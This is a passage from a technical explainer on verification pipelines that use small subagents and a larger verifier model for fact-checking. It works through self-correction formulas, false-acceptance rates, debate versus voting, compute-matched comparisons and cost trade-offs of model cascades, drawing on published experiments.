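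Feedback can also change b and c. If the next prompt states that the verifier has accepted $448 million, the subagents may be less likely to look for another figure. Suppose this cuts c from 0.20 to 0.05. If b stays at 0.02, the limit drops from 91% to 71%, even though each round is no more likely to turn a right verdict wrong.

### How well the model predicts accuracy

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derived the same formula and tested it on eight models and eight sets of questions on subjects including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Each model answered a question and then reconsidered its latest answer in each of five further rounds. The researchers estimated b and c from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the rest.

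The predicted curves were close to the measured ones, although Yang and colleagues judged this from plots and reported no overall measure of the error. They also chose the first answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model so that its starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Accuracy moved towards the same limit each time, as the formula predicts.

For this Llama model, b and c stayed nearly constant over the rounds. But the model received only its latest answer, without earlier answers or a verifier's verdict. Leaving those out removes much of the feedback that could make errors compound, so the formula may fit less well when a verifier keeps a record of what it has accepted.

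*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applied the model to mathematics problems. For one 7-billion-parameter language model, the predicted limits differed from the measured accuracies by 2.88% on average across five tests. The paper describes calculating the limits from changes observed in repeated runs. If the measured final accuracies came from the same runs, the match is partly automatic, because accuracy can settle only where repairs and losses balance.

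In their results, the effect of plain rethinking, in which a model repeatedly reconsiders its previous answer, depended heavily on the starting point. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and AMC 2023 comes from a mathematics competition.

| Model and test | No rethinking | Up to 8 rounds | Up to 16 | Up to 32 | Up to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 71.1% | 90.5% | 91.2% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
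| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 87.0% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 88.2% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 94.8% | 95.3% | 95.6% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 85.0% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The model that started at 71.1% gained almost 20 points, and the one that started at 94.8% gained less than one. Going beyond eight rounds made little difference on GSM8K. The AMC scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests the test had 40 questions, so the fall from 85% to 75% would be a difference of four correct answers and could be chance.

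### When one false acceptance is enough

Suppose a check accepts a wrong claim with probability f. If the system checks the claim n times and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.25 and n = 5, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%. Whether this matters depends on how the system uses each acceptance. If it follows the majority of the five checks, it accepts a false claim only when at least three are wrong, which happens 10% of the time.

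One acceptance is enough if it ends the loop. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong verdict 25% of the time and otherwise sends it back, and each return has a 20% chance of repairing it. Suppose also that the system always accepts a repaired verdict. The chance P that a wrong verdict eventually passes satisfies P = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80 × P, so

P = 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.75 × 0.80) = 62.5%

This holds even with an unlimited number of rounds. Cutting false acceptance to 5% lowers it to 21%. A developer who lets the loop run until a verdict passes gives every wrong verdict repeated chances to be accepted.

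A single acceptance can also do damage if it enters the next prompt. The verifier may start treating $448 million as settled and use it to plan the next questions, so later rounds no longer test the figure.

Assuming that checks are independent usually overstates the harm of repeating them. If the checker always accepts the same quarter of wrong claims and always rejects the rest, its chance of accepting a wrong claim stays at 25% however often it checks. The missed footnote is still a problem, though, because a checker that reads only the main table will probably accept $448 million the first time.

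If one rejection is enough to stop a claim, repeated checks let fewer wrong claims through but also reject more true ones. With five independent checks that each accept 25% of wrong claims, a wrong claim passes all five only 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1% of the time. If each check also rejects 10% of true claims, the five together reject 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of them.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) models a blind spot that all the checkers share. Suppose 15% of claims are wrong and 40% of those errors are ones that no checker can detect. Then 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% of all claims will be undetected errors however many checkers the developer adds. Five independent checkers that each catch half of the other errors bring the share of wrong claims down to 6.3%, so a sixth could remove at most 0.3 percentage points. Gutiérrez tested the theory only with calculations and simulations, and the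 formula assumes that repairs never introduce new errors.

### Five turns of self-checking

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured repeated false acceptance in six fairly small open models answering questions about medical images. Each model answered a question, and then a fresh copy of the same model judged whether the answer was correct and explained why. The model was then given the verdict and explanation in its next prompt and answered again. The loop had five turns.

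In a test on two datasets, with 696 questions per model, false acceptances accumulated over the turns. By turn five, a wrong answer had been accepted at least once for between 75.9% and 98.5% of the questions that a model had first answered wrongly. Accuracy fell for five of the six models, by as much as 17.2 points, and changed by 0.3 points for the sixth.

A larger comparison covered five datasets and 6,000 runs of the loop. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, a net loss of about 157 right answers. More than half the answers were wrong at the start, but the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them, depending on the dataset. If that range applies to all 3,528 wrong answers, the loop must also have changed roughly 210 to 365 of the 2,472 initially right answers to wrong ones, or 8% to 15%.

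Some of the spoiled answers may be due to the prompt template, which included the instruction to "provide a corrected answer" even when the verdict was favourable. This encourages a model to change an answer that was right. A developer could avoid this by requesting a new answer only after a rejection.

The formula for independent checks overstates how much repetition added to false acceptances. In a separate test of single checks, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average. Five independent checks at that rate would accept 99.8% of wrong answers at least once, but the share in the larger comparison was 87.7%. That share rose by only about 9 to 15 percentage points during the loop, depending on the dataset, so most of the false acceptances came at the first check.

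The models were also especially likely to accept their own mistakes. Jin and colleagues had all six judge 20,394 wrong answers without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how readily each judge accepted wrong answers and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A separate verifier would avoid this bias, although different models still share many errors.

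The researchers then kept the loop but replaced the check. After a model accepts an answer, it answers the question again without seeing the first answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. A fresh copy of the model answers that question without seeing either earlier answer. Another fresh copy decides which of the two earlier answers this observation supports, without knowing which came first.

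With this check, the share of initially wrong questions with a false acceptance fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. Accuracy was 41.20% before the loop began and 41.27% after five turns, compared with a final accuracy of 38.58% with the simple check. The better check prevented the loss of accuracy, but a gain of 0.07 percentage points did not justify running the loop at about nine model calls per check.

In a fact-check, the equivalent is the open question of whether any note changes 2025 revenue. This question helps only if the subagent can read the note, whereas the image models always had access to the whole image.

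### A second review that mostly added false findings

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested repeated review with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In the baseline, the model reviewed each item once. In the main alternative, the reviewer also asked questions, a separate session answered them as the author, and a new session reviewed the item again with the questions and answers. In another version, the second reviewer received only the item.

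| Review | Planted errors found, of 5 | False findings | Repeated findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.376 |
| Second review after questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.303 |
| Fresh second review | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.263 |

With questions and answers, the second review found an average of 0.37 more planted errors per item and added 3.24 false findings. Excluding repeats, about one in three findings from a single review was a planted error, compared with one in ten of the findings the second review added. In half of the items, the second review found no new planted errors.

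Repeated reviews add false findings, and accumulation explains this better than Song's argument that later reviewers invent problems because they feel pressure to find something new. One review produces about five false findings, and a second produces about as many, most of them different. The fresh second reviewer didn't know that anyone had reviewed the item before, so it had no reason to feel that pressure, yet it added the most false findings, 4.47 per item.

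Under the scoring, the number of false findings also could not go down. The totals match the first review's false findings plus the new ones from the second, so the second reviewer apparently could not withdraw anything. A verifier that used the second round to test the first round's findings might do better. The scoring also counted as false any finding that a program could not match to a planted error, including real faults that nobody had planted.

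The second review adds about nine false findings for each additional planted error it catches, so it is worthwhile if missing an error is more than nine times as bad as investigating a false finding. In a fact-check, opening the cited page might be enough to dismiss a false finding, and publishing a wrong verdict could easily be nine times as bad as that. F1 doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is.

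The pilot's results looked more like errors compounding. The questions and answers sometimes distracted the reviewer from the document. In one case, three of its four new findings criticised the author's answers. Song told later reviewers to focus on the document, but false findings fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per item. A verifier could make the same mistake by spending round two on the wording of a subagent's report instead of checking the claim.

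One of these experiments uses a small model to check its own answers, and the other uses a strong model that reads everything. Repeated checking can fail in both settings, but neither experiment tests small subagents under a larger verifier, so we can't take values of b and c from them for a verifier that works from reports.

### Agreement without new evidence

In the systems that Jin and colleagues and Song tested, one model fills every role. When several models see each other's answers, a model can also abandon a correct verdict to agree with the others. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debates between models with a simple majority vote and found that voting accounted for most of the improvement usually credited to debate. In their mathematical model, discussion changes each participant's beliefs but not the expected chance of being right.

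Discussion before a vote can remove the benefit of voting. Suppose five subagents are each right 60% of the time, independently. A majority vote is right 68% of the time. Now suppose that, before voting, the subagents repeatedly copy the answer of another subagent chosen at random until all five agree. The chance that all five end up with a given answer equals the share of subagents that held it at the start, so their unanimous answer is right only 60% of the time, less often than a vote taken before any copying.

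Some real models are persuasive, so copying between models isn't random. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that debate could lower accuracy over the rounds, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often gave up right answers after reading another model's reasoning. A weak subagent's confident explanation of why revenue was $448 million might likewise persuade a strong verifier to drop an earlier finding from note 7.

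Using different models may help. Song cites a comparison of five debate methods on nine benchmarks in which this was the only change that consistently improved results. But different models will still all give $448 million if they all use the main table.

A model's earlier mistakes can also lead it to make more. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models long series of simple steps and edited the record of each model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Because the researchers planted the errors, difficult questions can't explain the result, so it is fairly direct evidence that errors compound.

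Larger models also showed self-conditioning, but models that reasoned step by step before answering largely avoided it, so developers using current reasoning models may see less of it. These models can still reuse a wrong figure when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. Removing rejected reports from the prompt, or starting each round in a new session, reduces the influence of old errors. It also removes useful context, and in Song's test the fresh second review scored lower than the one that saw the questions and answers.

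### When more rounds help

The best evidence for extra rounds in a system with a large and a small model comes from Minions. When Narayan and colleagues raised the maximum number of rounds in the free chat from one to five, with Llama 3.2 as the small model, average accuracy across the three sets of questions rose by 8.5 points. In the chunked version, accuracy also rose with the number of rounds, by 6.1 points per round when the large model kept a scratchpad.

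Each extra round of chat cost $0.006 per question. The paper also reports that the chat gained 4.2 points per round, but four extra rounds at that rate would add 16.8 points, not 8.5. This mismatch leaves the size of the gain per round unclear, though the direction of the result is clear.

These rounds differ from the ones that lowered accuracy. With a limit of one round, the large model has to answer after a single exchange, even if the small model's reply doesn't answer the question. A second round lets it query the small model again for the missing information. The large model could also stop before the limit once it had enough information. The experiment therefore shows the value of finishing an incomplete search, but it doesn't show that rechecking a finished answer would help.

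In the revenue example, rereading page 52 would almost never repair the verdict, but reading note 7 very likely would. So c can be much higher in a round where subagents read a new source than in one where they repeat the question. This benefit ends once the subagents have found what the sources contain, which may be why a third turn of follow-up questions added nothing in He and colleagues' test.

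Reliable outside feedback helps by lowering b. Yang and colleagues simulated a perfect checker, which recognises every right answer and keeps it. With b = 0, accuracy after t rounds is

1 − (1 − c)ᵗ × (1 − a₀)

Starting from 85% accuracy with c = 0.20, this gives 95% after five rounds and approaches 100% with more. The simulation used the answer key, which a fact-checker doesn't have. A program that recomputes a growth rate or compares a quotation with the page is nearly a perfect checker for those narrow tasks, but it wouldn't detect a missed footnote.

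### What a stopping rule needs

The two-state model can also help to decide whether one particular claim deserves another round. Suppose the verifier's current verdict has a probability p of being right. Another round changes that probability by

(1 − p)c − pb = c − p(b + c)

Let r be the cost of a round as a fraction of the cost of a wrong verdict. The round is worth running only if the gain is larger than r, which means

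p < (c − r) ÷ (b + c)

Suppose a round of checking corrects a wrong verdict with probability c = 0.20 and overturns a correct one with probability b = 0.02. If only accuracy matters, the verifier should run another round when its current verdict is less than 91% likely to be correct. If running a round counts as one hundredth as bad as a wrong verdict, the threshold falls to 86%, and raising b to 0.08 lowers it to 68%. With a fixed number of rounds, even verdicts that are already 95% likely to be correct are checked again, although another round is then more likely to introduce an error than to fix one.

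Wang and colleagues built a similar rule into MarkovScale. It skips further rounds if the first answer is likely enough to be right, and otherwise stops once it reaches a target level of confidence. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and up to eight rounds, accuracy on GSM8K was 93.9%, compared with 88.4% for plain rethinking. Removing either the first-answer check or the stopping rule left accuracy unchanged on all five tests, and it fell only when both were removed. The system also used a separate model trained to score mathematical reasoning, so some of the gain may come from that model. A fact-checker would need an equally good way to score evidence.

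To use the rule, a developer has to measure b and c on claims with known labels, and a small sample won't be enough. Among 100 claims at 85% accuracy, only 15 verdicts are wrong. If a round repairs three of them, the estimate of c is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 48%. Even if b were known to be exactly 0.08, the limit could be anywhere between 35% and 86%. Adding claims that the system is known to get wrong would narrow this range. The developer should also measure rereading and opening new sources separately, because their values of c are likely to be very different.

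The verifier also needs a realistic estimate of p, so it has to count each source only once, no matter how many rounds the claim has passed.

A developer can also lower b directly by letting a later round overturn a verdict only if it cites evidence that earlier rounds did not have. In the revenue example, another report of the main table could not overturn a refutation based on note 7. The rule would also block some good repairs, such as when a subagent corrects a misreading by rereading the page. If it lowered b from 0.08 to 0.02 and c from 0.20 to 0.15, the limit would still rise from 71% to 88%.

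## Comparison with one model at the same cost

A developer could spend the money for subagents and extra rounds on a single model instead, and let it read the whole filing, reason for longer or answer several times. A pipeline that does better than one quick answer may do so only because it uses more computation. "The same cost" can mean the same number of calls, tokens or dollars, and which design does better can depend on which measure is used.

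### What to hold equal

Suppose a filing has 120,000 tokens. In the pipeline, 20 subagents each read a twentieth of it in one call, and the verifier makes one call to read 4,000 tokens of reports. The large model costs $2.50 per million input tokens, as in the earlier examples, and the small one costs $0.10. Leaving out the text that the models write, the designs compare as follows:

| | One large model | Pipeline |
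|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 21 |
| Tokens read | 120,000 | 124,000 |
| Cost | 30 cents | 2.2 cents |

If both designs make the same number of calls, the single model could read the filing 21 times, for $6.30. If they use the same number of tokens, each reads it about once. If they spend the same amount of money, the pipeline could run 13 times. Matching calls therefore favours the single model here, while matching dollars favours the pipeline.

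Calls also differ in length. In a debate, each agent reads the other agents' answers, so a debate uses more tokens than the same number of independent answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the answer's share of the tokens in one independent call. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate uses as many tokens as k = 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 independent answers. Comparing it with ten independent answers matches the number of calls but gives the debate twice the tokens.

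Researchers can rarely match every resource two systems use, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for unequal comparisons. A multi-agent design gets credit for a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of the resources being compared. A baseline that used no more of them and did at least as well rules out a gain. Minions scored slightly below GPT-4o at less than a fifth of its cloud cost, so that comparison neither shows a gain nor rules one out. A more useful baseline would be a single mid-priced model that reads the whole document and costs the same as the pipeline.

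### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, and did not count prompts or final answers. They used FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, both of which require several linked facts. The models were a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each system used the same model in every role.

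The single model could use the whole budget on one answer, while the multi-agent systems divided it. The parallel system is the closest to a verifier pipeline. A planner splits the question into independent subtasks, workers solve them, and an aggregator combines the results. In the sequential system, each worker continues from the previous worker's output. In the debate system, two models answer the question and criticise each other's answers, and a judge picks an answer. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two tests.

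| Thinking-token budget | Single model | Parallel | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 39.6% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning in any of these designs. At 1,000 tokens, the single model beat the parallel system on both tests, whichever model was used. The gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue (41.3% against 39.7%) and largest for the DeepSeek model on MuSiQue (40.7% against 31.7%).

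Debate sometimes beat the single model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single model scored 41.9%. Asking the single model to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so much of debate's advantage may have come from making the model think more.

The token budgets were upper limits, and the single model often stopped well short of them. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Qwen3 used an average of 1,462 tokens alone, 3,510 in the parallel system and 4,465 in the debate. So although debate and the single model performed about equally at high budgets, debate used many more tokens. Token counts for the Gemini models are less reliable. In one setting, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1,687 thinking tokens, but its visible reasoning came to about 359.

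Some of the multi-agent losses happened at a handoff. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 1,000 tokens, answered 124 MuSiQue questions correctly alone but not in the sequential system. In 23 of those cases, the right answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning but not in its final answer. The sequential system correctly answered 72 questions that the single model got wrong.

For a fact-checker, these experiments mainly show the downside of dividing up reasoning. The published prompts contain the question but no documents, so subagents had no long sources to read and the models apparently answered from memory. Every role used the same model, so there was no saving from having cheaper models do the reading.

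### Damaged reasoning

Multi-agent systems became competitive when Tran and Kiela damaged the text the models were working from. Qwen3 wrote its reasoning on MuSiQue questions, and a program replaced some of the tokens with random ones before the model answered.

| Share of reasoning replaced | Single model | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 22.3% |
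| 70% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The sequential system also scored slightly higher when the program blanked out 70% of the words (23.1% to 22.0%). The single model still scored higher when the program deleted 70% of the words or inserted 30 irrelevant sentences.

The program damaged the model's own reasoning and did not change any source material, although Tran and Kiela present the experiment as a test of degraded context. The sequential system writes out a result after each step, which may help later steps recover. The experiment doesn't show that a pipeline handles a long or badly scanned filing better than a single model does.

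### Coordination or extra samples

Choi, Zhu and Li's finding that voting accounts for most of the gain credited to debate also applies here, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses their results to separate the effect of voting from that of discussion. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote of five 74.7%, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. The extra samples added 7.6 points and the discussion then removed 3.1, so debate's net gain over a single answer was 4.5 points. (These differences use unrounded scores.) The vote used the debaters' own first answers, so it took less compute than the debate.

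The same problem affects other published results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat one answer from a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times. Multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with repeated samples or a matched budget. The studies cover different tasks and match different resources, so this average doesn't reliably predict how any particular system will perform.

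The data processing inequality implies that messages between agents can add information about the answer only if the agents have different evidence. In the revenue example, one subagent may have the main table, which lists $400 million in revenue for 2024, and another may have note 7, which lists $436 million for 2025. Neither can calculate the 9% growth rate alone, but a verifier with both reports can. A single model that reads both pages can also calculate it, without any messages.

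Giving agents different evidence may not be enough. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this on Hidden Profile, a task that divides the evidence between agents. Debate beat a vote with a smaller budget, but it scored below both a control with messages that did not match the question and the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So there is little sign that the model used what the other agents knew.

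### Crowded contexts

Reading messages also uses tokens. If each agent reads only the previous round, a debate among five agents over four rounds uses as many tokens as 50 independent answers, again with r = 0.5. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula gives 95 for agents that reread every earlier round.

*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) studies what happens when reading and reasoning share one limited token window. Suppose the window has 4,000 tokens, the question and fixed instructions take 600, and each message takes 600. A model working alone has 3,400 tokens left for reasoning, and one that reads four messages has 1,000. If a solution needs 1,500 tokens, only the model working alone can finish it.

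Across five open models and four reasoning tasks, voting on independent answers matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. Voting's advantage was largest with small context windows and almost disappeared with large ones. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which each agent had its own context window and debate did better than voting, so the result depends on what the researchers held equal.

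For a verifier, crowding can favour either design, depending on the length of the source. Reports totalling 4,000 tokens leave the verifier much more room to reason than a 120,000-token filing would, but reports about a short paragraph take up more room than the paragraph itself.

### What the 17.2 and 4.4 figures measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the often repeated claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and system structure. In the centralised system, an orchestrator directs three subagents and checks their work, much as a verifier does. In the independent system, three agents work separately and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.

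The figures can't mean that independent agents gave 17.2 times as many wrong answers. A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, and 17.2 times that would be over 900%. The paper has a separate measure for wrong answers, the multi-agent system's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The average success rates in the paper give:

- Independent agents: (1 − 0.370) ÷ (1 − 0.466) = 1.18
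- Central coordination: (1 − 0.463) ÷ (1 − 0.466) = 1.01

The 17.2 and 4.4 are "trace-level" figures. They estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in records of the runs. The paper describes this measure only in words, and, oddly, agents that never communicate have the highest value. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other properties of the systems, trace-level amplification had no significant effect on success (p = 0.66). These figures are therefore not evidence that adding a verifier cuts wrong verdicts by three quarters.

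### Which tasks gained from central coordination

Central coordination left the average success rate almost unchanged, but its effect varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Single agent | Central coordination | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research (Finance Agent) | 35% | 63% | +81% |
| Finding information on websites (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 63% | 62% | −1% |
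| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 51% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 28% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 28% | −50% |

The financial questions are easy to divide among subagents, since one can search company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before, and a single agent can look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns. The centralised system gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different subagents, which added messages but no useful work.

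Financial research is also the task most like checking the revenue claim, but the 81% gain may partly reflect a larger budget. Kim and colleagues say they matched reasoning tokens and the maximum number of steps, but their appendix allows a single agent at most ten steps, while three subagents with three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. The centralised system also had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the single agent, at nearly the same success rate. That implies it used about three times as many tokens, though the count may include tokens that the matching left out.

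Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of a task. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, and it held in 15 of 16 later checks. But the statistical term for this effect was no longer significant after they accounted for having only six benchmarks.

Most of these systems used one model in every role, but smaller tests on BrowseComp-Plus mixed strong and weak models. In all three model families, centralised teams with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents. This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that a better reader helps more than a better judge, and it is evidence against pairing a large verifier with the weakest available subagents.

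### A cheap model with a large one in reserve

A cascade is another way to combine a small model and a large one. The small model judges every claim, and the large model takes over when the small one is unsure. The large model then reads the evidence itself instead of a subagent's report.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested a cascade on 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a supplied document. The cheap model was Jev, a commercial model that returns a label and a probability but no text. The large model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average over 11 datasets, and false acceptance is the share of unsupported claims that a system accepted as supported.

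| System | Balanced accuracy | False acceptance | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.27% | 23.23% | $0.05 |
| Astra alone | 73.83% | 14.14% | $8.93 |
| Cascade | 74.10% | 19.22% | $2.92 |

The cascade matched Astra's accuracy at a third of the cost but passed more unsupported claims. The difference in false acceptance was 5.08 points, with a 95% interval from 1.52 to 9.09. (After correction for 13 tests, it was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

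Balanced accuracy hides this because it gives both kinds of error equal weight. The published figures imply these counts for the two models alone:

| | Unsupported claims passed, of 198 | Supported claims rejected, of 297 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 46 | 54 |
| Astra | 28 | 79 |

Jev made seven fewer errors than Astra in total, with 25 fewer false rejections but 18 more false acceptances. Astra is therefore the better checker on these claims if accepting an unsupported claim is more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a supported one. For a fact-checker that publishes its verdicts, it will usually be much worse than that.

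Jev's confidence may have contributed little to the cascade, since do Rosario and Atef got about equally good results by sending claims to Astra at random, at a cost of $2.81 per 1,000. Based on the costs, the cascade seems to have sent Astra about a third of the claims. Sending Astra a random third would give a false acceptance rate of roughly 0.68 × 23.23% + 0.32 × 14.14% = 20.3%, close to the cascade's 19.22%. The cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev alone, and its balanced accuracy was 0.83 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

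The cascade saves $6.01 per 1,000 claims compared with Astra. In this sample, 40% of claims were unsupported. At that rate, the cascade would falsely accept about 20 more claims per 1,000 than Astra, so the developer saves about 30 cents per extra false acceptance. If only 5% of claims were unsupported, the saving would be about $2.37 per extra false acceptance. These figures leave out any supported claims that the cascade accepts and Astra would reject.

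### Choosing between the designs

Subagents save money only when the source is long enough. At the prices used above, a pipeline costs $0.10 × L + $2.50 × R, where L is the length of the source and R is everything the verifier reads, both in millions of tokens. A single large model costs $2.50 × L, so the pipeline is cheaper only if L is more than 1.04 times R. If the verifier reads 4,000 tokens of reports and instructions, the source must be at least 4,200 tokens long. Astra's requests in the cascade test averaged 843 tokens, including the claim and the document, so subagents would have made that task more expensive. Every extra round increases R, which raises the minimum source length.

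Above that length, the pipeline suits claims whose parts subagents can check independently. The date the Ohio plant opened doesn't depend on the revenue figure, so separate subagents can check them. The growth rate depends on whether a note restates revenue, and the claim about the cause depends on both the growth and the plant's sales. One model should check those connected parts together, with the relevant passages in its context.

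If false acceptances are especially harmful, the developer should compare designs by how many false claims they accept at the developer's actual budget. A cascade can also send the large model every claim that the cheap model accepts, instead of the ones it is unsure about. Jev accepted about 58% of the claims, so this would cost around $5.26 per 1,000. A false claim would pass only if both models accepted it, so the false acceptance rate could not exceed Astra's 14.14% on the same claims. The system would also reject at least 27% of supported claims, the share that Astra rejects on its own.

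A pipeline is also safer if the verifier can reopen the sources. Having it read a twentieth of the filing raises the pipeline's cost from 2.2 cents to 3.7 cents, about an eighth of the cost of having the large model read everything. Cheap subagents may then be good enough, because their main job is to find the pages the verifier should read. If the verifier can't reopen the sources, the developer should pay for better subagents or have one model read the whole filing.
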